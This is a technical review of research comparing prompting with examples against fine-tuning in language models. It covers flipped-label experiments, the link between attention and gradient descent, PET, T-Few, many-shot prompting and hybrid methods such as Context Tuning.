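Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named and measured task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They tested GPT-3 and two families of Meta models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about ten points after eight demonstrations. The researchers then replaced the labels with numbers and reassigned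 them for every prompt, so that the models could not have learned their meanings in pretraining. More demonstrations barely helped the small models but steeply improved the largest ones. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with numbers as with ordinary labels.

That looks like task learning, but Pan and colleagues pointed out that a model might match the numbers to a concept it already has. If it works out that 0 goes with complaints and 1 with praise, it has learned new labels for a distinction it already knew. With numbers as labels, accuracy rose less on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another than on sentiment. The researchers took this as a sign that models depend more on natural wording and on what they learned in pretraining for the harder task.

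### Can a prompt override pretraining?

Flipped labels are a harder test, because a model that relies on what it already knows will go against the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations for each label and measured accuracy against the true labels. If a model with 90% accuracy followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly, its accuracy would fall to 10%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, but OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the prompt most of the time.

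OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models, and their training also differed from GPT-3's. The results for Google's three PaLM models are better evidence that size matters, since all three had the same training data. When the labels were flipped, the small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while accuracy fell as low as 31% in larger ones. Small models also had more trouble than large ones with labels such as "foo" and "bar". These tests used only 100 questions per dataset, but *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) describes a similar test with 1,000 prompts per dataset and five random seeds, in which flipped labels again affected larger models more.

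Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, retested random labels and found that they do matter. Min and colleagues had looked only at which answer a model chose, mostly with 16 demonstrations and in models under 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues also measured the probabilities behind the answers, and used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. On film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of the right answer by 0.51 for the largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, which is equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by e⁻⁰·⁵¹, or about 0.6. The same model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

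The loss of confidence shows that the models used the pairing of inputs and labels. It doesn't contradict the earlier accuracy scores, because a model can lose confidence without changing its answers. In some of the larger models, accuracy fell too, sometimes almost to chance.

The same researchers also built a task that no model could have seen. They took private messages between two members of their team and asked models who wrote each one. All but one of the models beat guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved with more examples and with size. The models may have known in general how writing styles differ, but they could not have known these two people's habits, so this is the clearest evidence here that a prompt can teach a model something new.

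With flipped labels, the models that Kossen and colleagues tested got more answers right than wrong, but they remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off as the prompt filled up. Under a simple Bayesian account, enough examples would close this gap. If the flipped task starts out a million times less probable than the ordinary one and each example favours it by five to one, nine examples would make it the more probable of the two, and twelve would make it over 200 times as probable. The models either assigned the flipped task almost no initial probability or did not weigh the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

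There is evidence for both. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a formula based on belief updating predicted a model's behaviour with flipped labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out cases. The model needed many more examples to follow flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if the flipped task starts out very improbable. But Kossen and colleagues also found that when they switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the reverse, the labels nearer the end had more influence, although the prompt contained equal numbers of both. Under the simple form of Bayes' rule used above, the order would make no difference.

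Researchers still disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples in a prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they can't, because words like "positive" keep the meaning they acquired in pretraining. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped tasks, including some with only about 1.3 billion parameters. But it measured improvement as demonstrations were added, and a model can improve without getting most answers right, so the two results may be compatible.

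Fine-tuning can override labels' old meanings more easily than prompting can. In a flipped-label test in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly, fine-tuning did better, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples did especially well. With fewer than ten examples, though, part of fine-tuning's advantage arose only because the fine-tuned model was close to guessing, which scores better on flipped labels than confidently giving the usual answer.

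Studies of models' internals also support the distinction between recognizing a task and learning it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the effect of removing attention heads, the small units that move information from one part of the text to another. Removing one set left the model unable to recognize the task, while removing a different set mainly made its answers less accurate. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

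### Facts that a prompt could not bring out

A model may also have the knowledge for a task and still fail to use it, however many examples the prompt contains. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in a small model trained from scratch. Its training text gave eight facts about each of 256 invented subjects, much as an encyclopedia might give a landmark's country and year of construction. The words between a subject and a fact indicated which type of fact followed.

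The researchers then left those words out. A prompt listed several subjects, each followed by the same type of fact, and ended with a new subject. The real-world equivalent would be a list of landmarks and their countries. The model could recall the facts from text like its training data, but its accuracy on these prompts was close to zero. It could not work out from the examples which type of fact to give.

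Fine-tuning on half of the subjects also solved the problem for the other half. The model must have learned the facts about those other subjects in pretraining, since they were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning had taught it to infer the type of fact from the examples. Fine-tuning worked even when its sequences had a few extra words between subject and fact, and so did not match the test format.

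So fine-tuning, too, can draw out knowledge the model already has. This is one reason a small training set might be enough, but the experiment doesn't show how small. The researchers could combine 128 of the 256 subjects into an enormous number of different sequences, and accuracy on the other subjects kept improving as they included more subjects in fine-tuning.

### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

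The third step of the argument would look much stronger if a model processed its prompt by doing what fine-tuning does, but without saving the result. In one simple case, this is exactly what happens.

Take a model that predicts a number y from a list of numbers x by the rule ŷ = w·x. The dot means multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of x and adding up the results. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss and its gradient are

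L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If the weights start at zero, the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x_q is

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention layer can compute the same sum without changing any weights. Attention combines information from different places in the text. It computes a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ, for each earlier item, and a query, q, for the current item. In the simplified version called linear attention, the output is Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q), so the items whose keys best match the query contribute the most. The two formulas are identical if the keys are the example inputs, the query is the new input, and each value is ηyᵢ.

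If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the learning rate η is 0.2, and the new input is 3, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 and a prediction of 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention multiplies each label by the match between its input and the new one, then adds the results to get 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2 again gives 6. This is correct because both examples fit the rule y = 2x, but one step is enough only because 0.2 is the ideal learning rate for these two points. With a third example that fits the same rule, (3, 6), the same learning rate would give 16.8.

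Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that a single linear attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent. When they trained attention-only models, the learned weights matched their construction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) extended the result to a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size in different directions. The title of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests only that transformers "may" learn a similar mechanism for classification with softmax attention, the standard kind.

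How closely attention matches a gradient step depends on the setting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared a trained linear attention layer with an exact gradient step on 10,000 new regression problems and found almost no difference. They then added nonlinear layers, which real language models also have, and used real data. The match stayed close on bicycle rentals but was weaker on Californian house prices, where a few extreme values distort the comparisons between inputs. They used the theory to guide the design of a method and said they did not take it as a literal description of what language models compute.

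### Do real language models meet the assumptions?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the theory describes models unlike language models. Researchers had trained models only on example pairs from one family of problems, such as linear regression, and tested them on the same family. Language models are trained on ordinary text and learn to use examples as a by-product.

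Real models' weights also differ from those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real model. The construction's weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, whereas a real model has to handle prompts of any length.

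Shen and colleagues' most direct argument against equating prompting with training concerns order. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas order often matters in a prompt. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news articles in ten different orders, its output varied much more than it did after fine-tuning. A model might instead process the examples one at a time, and updates made in sequence do depend on order. The researchers tested two such sequential methods, and prompting was still clearly more sensitive to order.

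They then compared prompting and fine-tuning, using the same one to eight examples for both. The model's ten most likely words overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Prompting was also more accurate in most cases. LLaMA-7B classified 42% of news articles correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512. On film reviews the figures were 49% and 75%. Shen and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning needed many more examples to roughly match the accuracy of prompting with a few. They suggested that prompting did better because the model recognized the task and used what it had already learned.

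These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the original theory, in which gradient descent runs for one or a few steps on a small model hidden inside the large one. Shen and colleagues instead fine-tuned for 200 epochs. They also tried updating only one matrix in a single layer and got similar results, but acknowledged that they couldn't search every part of the network. They accepted that prompting and fine-tuning might be equivalent under narrower conditions, such as for certain tasks.

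Even an exact match would not make prompting and fine-tuning interchangeable. In the theory, pretraining on many similar problems determines the learning rate and which features of the inputs the model compares. Someone who fine-tunes a model on 32 reviews has to choose the learning rate and the number of steps, and those steps can change billions of weights.

### Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using prompts

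Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which is another sign that the two kinds of learning are different. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows how this happens in a linear attention model. The model can initially infer many different linear rules from examples. Without examples, it always predicts zero, because the rules average out to zero. The paper then considers fine-tuning the model to apply one particular rule without examples.

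If fine-tuning can change all the attention weights, the model learns that rule as accurately as the noise in the data allows. But in the solution analysed, it stores the rule in its value matrix and averages the result over everything in the prompt, so it no longer compares the new input with the examples. With nine examples and one new input, the new input determines only a tenth of the prediction. As the number of examples grows, the error rises towards that of a model that always predicts zero, even on the rule it was fine-tuned for.

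Training only the value matrix avoids most of the damage because the weights that compare inputs don't change. The model then learns the new rule slightly less well, but the difference is small when the inputs have many dimensions. Adding prompts with examples to the fine-tuning data improves few-shot performance on the new rule but can make it worse on other rules.

Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on humanities questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with no examples in the prompt. Its zero-shot accuracy rose, but its accuracy with seven examples fell. When they trained only the value matrices, zero-shot accuracy improved by about as much and few-shot accuracy held up. They presented this as supporting evidence, since the theory describes a much simpler model.

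Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with a version that Google had fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The smallest instruction-tuned model scored 9.6 points higher with unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". But none of the instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels often enough to score below chance on the original labels, as the original PaLM had done. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training included no flipped labels. What a fine-tuned model can do with a prompt therefore depends on what the fine-tuning data trained it to do.

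### How many examples would fine-tuning need?

If a prompt only identifies a task, its examples need to provide very little information. In the Bayesian case, five examples were enough to pick one task out of 100. Fine-tuning might also need few examples if it only has to make an existing ability the default. But the Bayesian calculation assumes the weights don't change, so it can't predict how many gradient steps or examples that would take. It also gives no reason to expect quick results on a task the model can't yet do.

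The number of examples needed to teach a new rule depends on the rule. In Lee and colleagues' linear model, a rule with d unknown numbers takes about d examples before a prompt gives better predictions than no examples, at least when the data has no noise and pretraining used long prompts. A rule with 100 times as many unknowns would therefore need about 100 times as many examples. By contrast, the Bayesian model needed only three more examples to choose among 100 times as many known tasks. Success with 32 examples on film reviews is thus a poor guide to how many a company would need to teach a model its own system for sorting complaints.

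The gradient-descent account comes closest to supporting the third step of the argument. If it described in-context learning exactly, a prompt and a single gradient step on the same examples would give the same prediction, and both methods would need the same number of examples. But the exact match holds only for simplified models, and the gradient step in that match updates an inner model much smaller than the network that fine-tuning changes. In LLaMA-7B, eight examples had less effect when used for training than when placed in a prompt. None of the three accounts gives a rule for converting a number of demonstrations into a number of training examples, so researchers have to measure how the two methods compare.

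## Given the same few examples, does prompting or fine-tuning do better?

Neither method is consistently better. When researchers have given the same model the same examples, the two methods have often scored within a few points of each other, and which did better has depended on the model, the task and how the fine-tuning was done. Two well-known results in favour of fine-tuning, PET in 2020 and T-Few in 2022, compared a fine-tuned model with GPT-3, a different and far larger model. They showed that a small training set can produce a good model, but they are weaker evidence for the third step of the argument, that training on a set of examples teaches a model at least as much as putting them in its prompt.

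### PET: 32 labelled examples and 20,000 unlabelled ones

Schick and Schütze used pattern-exploiting training (PET), which turns every task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise like the one with the film reviews. A pattern rewrites the input as a cloze question, which is a text with a blank in it, and a verbalizer assigns a word to each label. For BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, one pattern is the passage followed by "Question:", the question, "Answer:" and the blank, and one verbalizer uses "yes" and "no".

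The model gives each candidate word a score s for the blank, and PET turns the scores into probabilities:

p(yes) = e^s(yes) / (e^s(yes) + e^s(no))

With scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 73%. Fine-tuning then raises the correct word's score relative to the other word's.

PET uses several wordings because a model may handle one much better than another, and 32 examples are too few to find out which. It fine-tunes three copies of the model for each combination of pattern and verbalizer, or 18 copies for BoolQ. Together, the copies label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and a final classifier trains on those labels.

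ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters, scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE after PET training on 32 labelled examples per task. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples in its prompt. PET was ahead by 12 points on CB and eight on WSC, GPT-3 was ahead by five on ReCoRD, and both scored close to chance on WiC.

Schick and Schütze's use of unlabelled examples, which GPT-3 didn't have, doesn't seem to explain the result. On three tasks, they left out the final classifier and combined the predictions of the fine-tuned copies directly. The average score rose from 66.6 to 68.0, so the unlabelled text was only needed to compress many models into one.

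The choice of base model mattered more. Replacing ALBERT with RoBERTa, a similar model, lowered the average score on these tasks by eight points, and replacing it with GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right as GPT-3 does, lowered it by 20. The researchers had chosen ALBERT because it was the best model of its kind on the full SuperGLUE training sets, so their choice relied on far more than 32 labels per task.

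PET also depended on its patterns. When the researchers fine-tuned ALBERT in the ordinary way, without patterns, it averaged 43.0 on the same three tasks, only a little better than the 38.5 it reached with patterns and no labelled examples.

Schick and Schütze did make one comparison within a single model. They used XLNet because ALBERT can't take in 32 examples at once, and XLNet accepts longer texts. On CB, PET reached 88.7% accuracy and prompting 56.3%. On RTE, which has two possible answers, PET reached 60.4% and prompting 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. The comparison therefore mainly shows that fine-tuning can work in a model that barely benefits from a prompt.

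### T-Few: a better score at a lower cost

The T-Few recipe of Liu and colleagues starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks phrased as prompts. T-Few keeps T0's weights fixed and adds a parameter-efficient method called (IA)³, which multiplies the keys and values in attention, and the intermediate results in the feed-forward layers, by learned numbers. If a layer produces (2, −1, 3) and the learned numbers are (1.1, 1, 0.5), the next step receives (2.2, −1, 1.5). The multipliers all start at one, so the model initially behaves as before, and they take up only 4.2 megabytes per task.

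Training minimizes the sum of three losses. One is the ordinary language-model loss on the right answer. The second, the unlikelihood loss, averages −log(1 − p) over the tokens of the wrong answers, so it is high when the model finds a wrong answer probable. The third compares whole answers. It takes β, the average log-probability per token of each answer, and computes

L = −log [e^β(right) / Σ e^β(each answer)]

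If β is −0.5 for the right answer and −1 for the only wrong one, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The two extra losses bring training closer to the test, which counts the model as correct if it ranks the right answer above the others. In a smaller version of T0 with all its weights trained, adding these losses raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%.

On nine datasets that T0 had not trained on, with 20 to 70 examples each, T0 fine-tuned with the T-Few method had a median accuracy of 72.4%. GPT-3 reached 66.6% with the examples in its prompt. But T0 scored 66.9% with no examples, so its multitask training had already brought it to about GPT-3's accuracy, and fine-tuning on the small datasets added 5.5 points. T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than with none. Fine-tuning therefore clearly beat prompting for T0, though a model trained to follow instructions without examples may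 be unusually bad at using them.

Liu and colleagues had also used the same nine datasets to develop the recipe. A better test is RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, no validation set and hidden test answers. Without any adjustment, T-Few scored 75.8%, against 73.5% for a human baseline, 69.6% for PET and 62.7% for GPT-3. This is good evidence that 50 examples can be enough to fine-tune a well-prepared model for such tasks. It doesn't separate the benefit of fine-tuning from the benefit of preparing the model, which included training the (IA)³ multipliers for 100,000 steps on T0's original tasks.

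T-Few also needed little computation. Training took about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or half an hour on one graphics processor at a cost of about $2. GPT-3 would use about as many operations to answer 20 questions with 41 examples in each prompt. After training, T-Few needed about 1.1 × 10¹² operations per question, while GPT-3 needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, over 1,000 times as many.

Only part of that difference comes from the method. Storing GPT-3's intermediate results for the examples would cut the computation it needs per question by a factor of about 40. The remaining factor of about 32 comes from the models. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T0, and T0 uses only half of its parameters to process each token.

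### The same models and the same 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same seven models from Meta's OPT family, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned each model on 16 examples or put 16 examples in its prompt, and repeated this with ten different draws of examples and up to three patterns. Two of the datasets, MNLI and RTE, ask whether one sentence follows from another. The third, QQP, asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

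They used HANS as an out-of-distribution test of the first task. Its sentence pairs expose models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. Earlier studies had found that prompted models did better on such tests, but those studies had compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller.

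On the original datasets, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well. On HANS, the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 8 to 12 points higher on average with fine-tuning than with prompting. Smaller models showed little difference. At 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored two points lower than prompting after training on RTE and the same after training on MNLI. Both methods were also inconsistent. On MNLI, only four of the ten draws produced a prompt that worked well on HANS for the largest model, and on QQP, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

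These HANS averages depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, one tests from the 40 epochs of fine-tuning. The figures above come from the checkpoints that scored best on the original dataset. When Mosbach and colleagues instead chose the checkpoints that scored best on HANS, smaller models did well too. At 2.7 billion parameters, seven of ten models trained on RTE did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. The researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning also did better at 30 billion parameters fits selection by HANS score better than selection by score on the original dataset.

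Someone with 16 labelled examples usually has no labelled data from an unfamiliar source with which to choose a model. The researchers found that 50 such examples would be enough, since scores on 50 correlated at 0.99 with scores on the whole test for a 13-billion-parameter model. But that is about three times as many examples as the training set contains. The study is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can generalise at least as well as prompting, but weaker evidence that it generalises better.

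Results with the Pythia models were similar to those with OPT. Fine-tuning on RTE gave higher HANS scores than prompting at four of five sizes, by two to eight points, and the same score at the fifth, even when checkpoints were chosen using RTE. Fine-tuning with LoRA did about as well as training all the weights.

### Learning an artificial grammar

Models have usually been trained on sentence pairs like those in MNLI, so a good score may reflect that earlier training. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by inventing languages whose strings follow probabilistic grammars. In one grammar, one part of a string is either 987 or 87, another is 65 or 645, and a third is 31 or 123. Higher-level rules determine the orders in which these parts may appear. One permitted sequence is 8764531, which combines 87, 645 and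 31. The model sees only example strings, with no instruction, and has to infer the rules from them.

The researchers tested 18 models from six families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 1 to 1,024 strings. They gave both methods the same strings. For fine-tuning they took the best result from 50 epochs, and for prompting the best result from showing the strings 1 to 16 times.

Ghosh and colleagues devised a discriminative test, in which they altered one token in grammatical strings to break the rules and checked whether the model gave the altered strings a higher loss than the originals. They didn't rely on the usual measure, the loss on new grammatical strings, because a model that has learned only that the strings consist of digits will have a lower loss on ungrammatical strings of digits too. That loss is also hard to compare between methods, because fine-tuning changes the weights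 and prompting changes the input.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two grammatical strings have losses of 0.4 and 0.6, and two ungrammatical ones have losses of 0.5 and 0.9. The grammatical string has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75.

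Fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models when the test strings came from the language they had learned, and its lead grew with the number of example strings. Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in a prompt, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in a few models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

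For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. When the researchers repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better, as it had for Mosbach and colleagues. The similar results may therefore be specific to artificial languages.

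Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods' inductive biases, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize beyond its examples. They measured the correlation between the losses after fine-tuning and after prompting on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples rose. Learners that know little about a language will find similar strings hard, but by the time they know it well they may have learned it differently. Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to which tokens made up the strings. It did worst with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same.

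This is the best evidence here for the third step of the argument where the model has to learn a new rule. It supports the fourth step less strongly, because near-perfect scores required hundreds of strings. The researchers also didn't search widely for good learning rates or batch sizes, and they didn't test instruction-tuned models or parameter-efficient methods.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

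Models newer than GPT-3 can take hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, which is called many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), tested it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that it improved on few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that many-shot prompting did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on certain tasks, such as translation for languages with little training text.

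Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared the methods in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, with longer-context versions for the prompts. Their five classification datasets had between 6 and 151 labels. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 37 points on average. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up. Full fine-tuning had the highest scores on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in a prompt. On the dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

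The main confound is that the fine-tuned models used a classification layer with one output per label, whereas the prompted models wrote out the label's name. Bertsch and colleagues reduced this difference by building the layer from the model's existing weights for the first token of each label. But when a dataset has many labels, the layer is still trained on few examples of each, which they say probably explains its poor results.

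One similar example in a prompt can be enough. To test whether long prompts work mainly by letting the model look up relevant examples, the researchers divided the examples into blocks and let them influence one another's representations only within a block, while keeping all of them visible to the test question. On a set of banking queries, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the usual performance. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, found a compatible result when they compared language models with simple classifiers trained on the examples from a prompt. When the examples were relevant, the language models' answers resembled the classifiers', and on average they were closer to those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than to those of a classifier trained by gradient descent. When the examples were less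 relevant, the language models did better than both, probably because they could rely on their pretraining.

Looking up similar examples helps less when the answer is a whole essay. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning on 3 to 250 pairs of instructions and answers, using models without instruction tuning. GPT-4 graded their replies in two-turn conversations. On first replies, Mistral-7B did equally well with both methods up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompts of 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match its best prompts. On second replies, fine-tuning did better for both models. Each example contained only one question and answer, and the prompted models seem to have imitated that format.

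Bohnet and colleagues found that the better method can depend on the task, even within one model. They compared methods on 13 benchmarks, using the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and giving each method the same 64 or 128 examples. Fine-tuning did far better on two planning tasks, one of which was rearranging blocks to match a target. On four tasks that involve labelling the words of a sentence, prompting was best with 64 examples, but fine-tuning nearly matched it with 128. More examples made little difference to performance on factual questions and school mathematics with any method.

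The researchers deliberately used standard settings and did not stop training early, and full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's other abilities. After training on 64 sentences labelled with parts of speech, the model scored zero on general factual questions. When given instructions for other tasks, it sometimes tagged the words instead of following the instructions. A learning rate ten times lower prevented the worst of this, but the model then failed to learn the tagging task. LoRA preserved the model's general knowledge with 64 examples, and prompting does not put that knowledge at risk.

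More examples don't always improve a prompt, either. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved steadily with more examples on tasks that depend on knowledge, but not on two that depend on reasoning. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that many-shot prompts helped GPT-4.1 on eight reasoning tasks but not on a set of academic benchmarks. The 150-example prompts took up 23,921 tokens, compared with 1,277 for eight examples. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%, while the researchers' own model, trained specifically for many-shot prompts, improved by over 15%.

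Where many examples do help, it matters less which ones they are. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found across 18 datasets that having enough examples to fill the context window had become more important than selecting the best ones. On banking queries, Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing the most similar examples instead of random ones raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. This method needs a large labelled collection to search, so "one example" refers to the length of the prompt and not the amount of labelled data, as with GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores.

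### Training on top of a prompt

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, begin by running the examples through the model and storing the keys and values that attention computes for them. Ordinary prompting would use these as they are. Context Tuning improves them by gradient descent and leaves the weights unchanged. It minimizes

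Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | C₋ᵢ, xᵢ)

where C₋ᵢ is the stored material for every example except the i-th. Without this exclusion, the model could reduce the loss by copying the answer from storage. The method also drops some of the stored tokens at random during training, to discourage the model from relying on any one of them. With neither precaution, it did worse than ordinary prompting on MMLU.

A related method, Attention-Patching, writes the effect of a prompt into the model's weights. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, ran a set of questions and answers through a model with and without examples in front of them, and recorded how each attention layer's output changed. They then fitted a linear correction that reproduces the change and added it to the weights. The model no longer needs the examples in its prompt, but fitting the correction requires labelled questions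 and answers.

Both groups also tested plain prompting and LoRA on the same models. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first four rows come from Lu and colleagues, where the hybrid is Context Tuning, and the last three come from Woo and colleagues, where the hybrid is Attention-Patching.

| Model | Test | No examples | Prompting | LoRA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26 language tasks | 34.9 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
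| Llama 3.2 1B | ARC, visual puzzles | 1.0 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 35.8 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 40.9 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12 classification tasks | 73.5 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | The same 12 tasks | 82.2 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | The same 12 tasks | 61.0 | 68.5 | 62.8 | 70.4 |

In five of the seven rows, prompting and LoRA are within 1.5 points of each other. The exceptions are GPT-2, an old model that gained almost nothing from examples in its prompt, and the small Qwen model, which gained little from LoRA. In the first four rows, every method had the same examples, at most 16 per task. Woo and colleagues ran LoRA and the other baselines with the settings from their original papers, so in the last three rows, the methods may not have had the same number of examples.

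The averages hide large differences between tasks. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, prompting scored 19 points higher than LoRA on CB, while LoRA scored 6 points higher on sorting questions by type. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, both did worse than the model with no examples.

The hybrids did better than both plain methods in six of the seven rows. Context Tuning also beat prompting in larger models, raising Qwen3-32B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 63.1% to 69.1%. Another technique, test-time training, uses nearly the same leave-one-out loss but updates LoRA weights. It matched Context Tuning's accuracy in the first four rows but took at least twice as long to train. Applying both techniques gave the best results on all four tests, so neither alone had made full use of the examples. The hybrids' gains suggest that ordinary prompting and ordinary LoRA training also fail to make full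 use of a small set of examples.

Another variant, in-context fine-tuning, trains the weights on prompts that contain examples, so that the model improves at using them. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested it with four models on translation, database queries and parsing sentences in several languages. If the examples in the training prompts were random, the model later gained little from relevant ones. If they were always similar to the question, the model became more likely to copy the examples' answers and did worse on questions with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

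### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from unequal comparisons. PET and T-Few used different base models from GPT-3, and the earlier claims that prompting generalises better also relied on comparisons between different base models. Ghosh and colleagues add that several studies favourable to prompting fine-tuned too briefly, in one case for a single epoch, while some favourable to fine-tuning gave the two methods different numbers of examples.

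"Fine-tuning" can mean very different procedures, even with the same model and examples. Mosbach and colleagues trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" at a learning rate of 0.00001 and kept the best checkpoint. Bohnet and colleagues started at 0.001, a hundred times higher, and did not keep the best checkpoint. The right rate depends on the model and the training software, but a gap of that size could easily change which method does better. PET's results show how much the output format alone can matter. Prompting also has settings, such as the wording and order of the examples.

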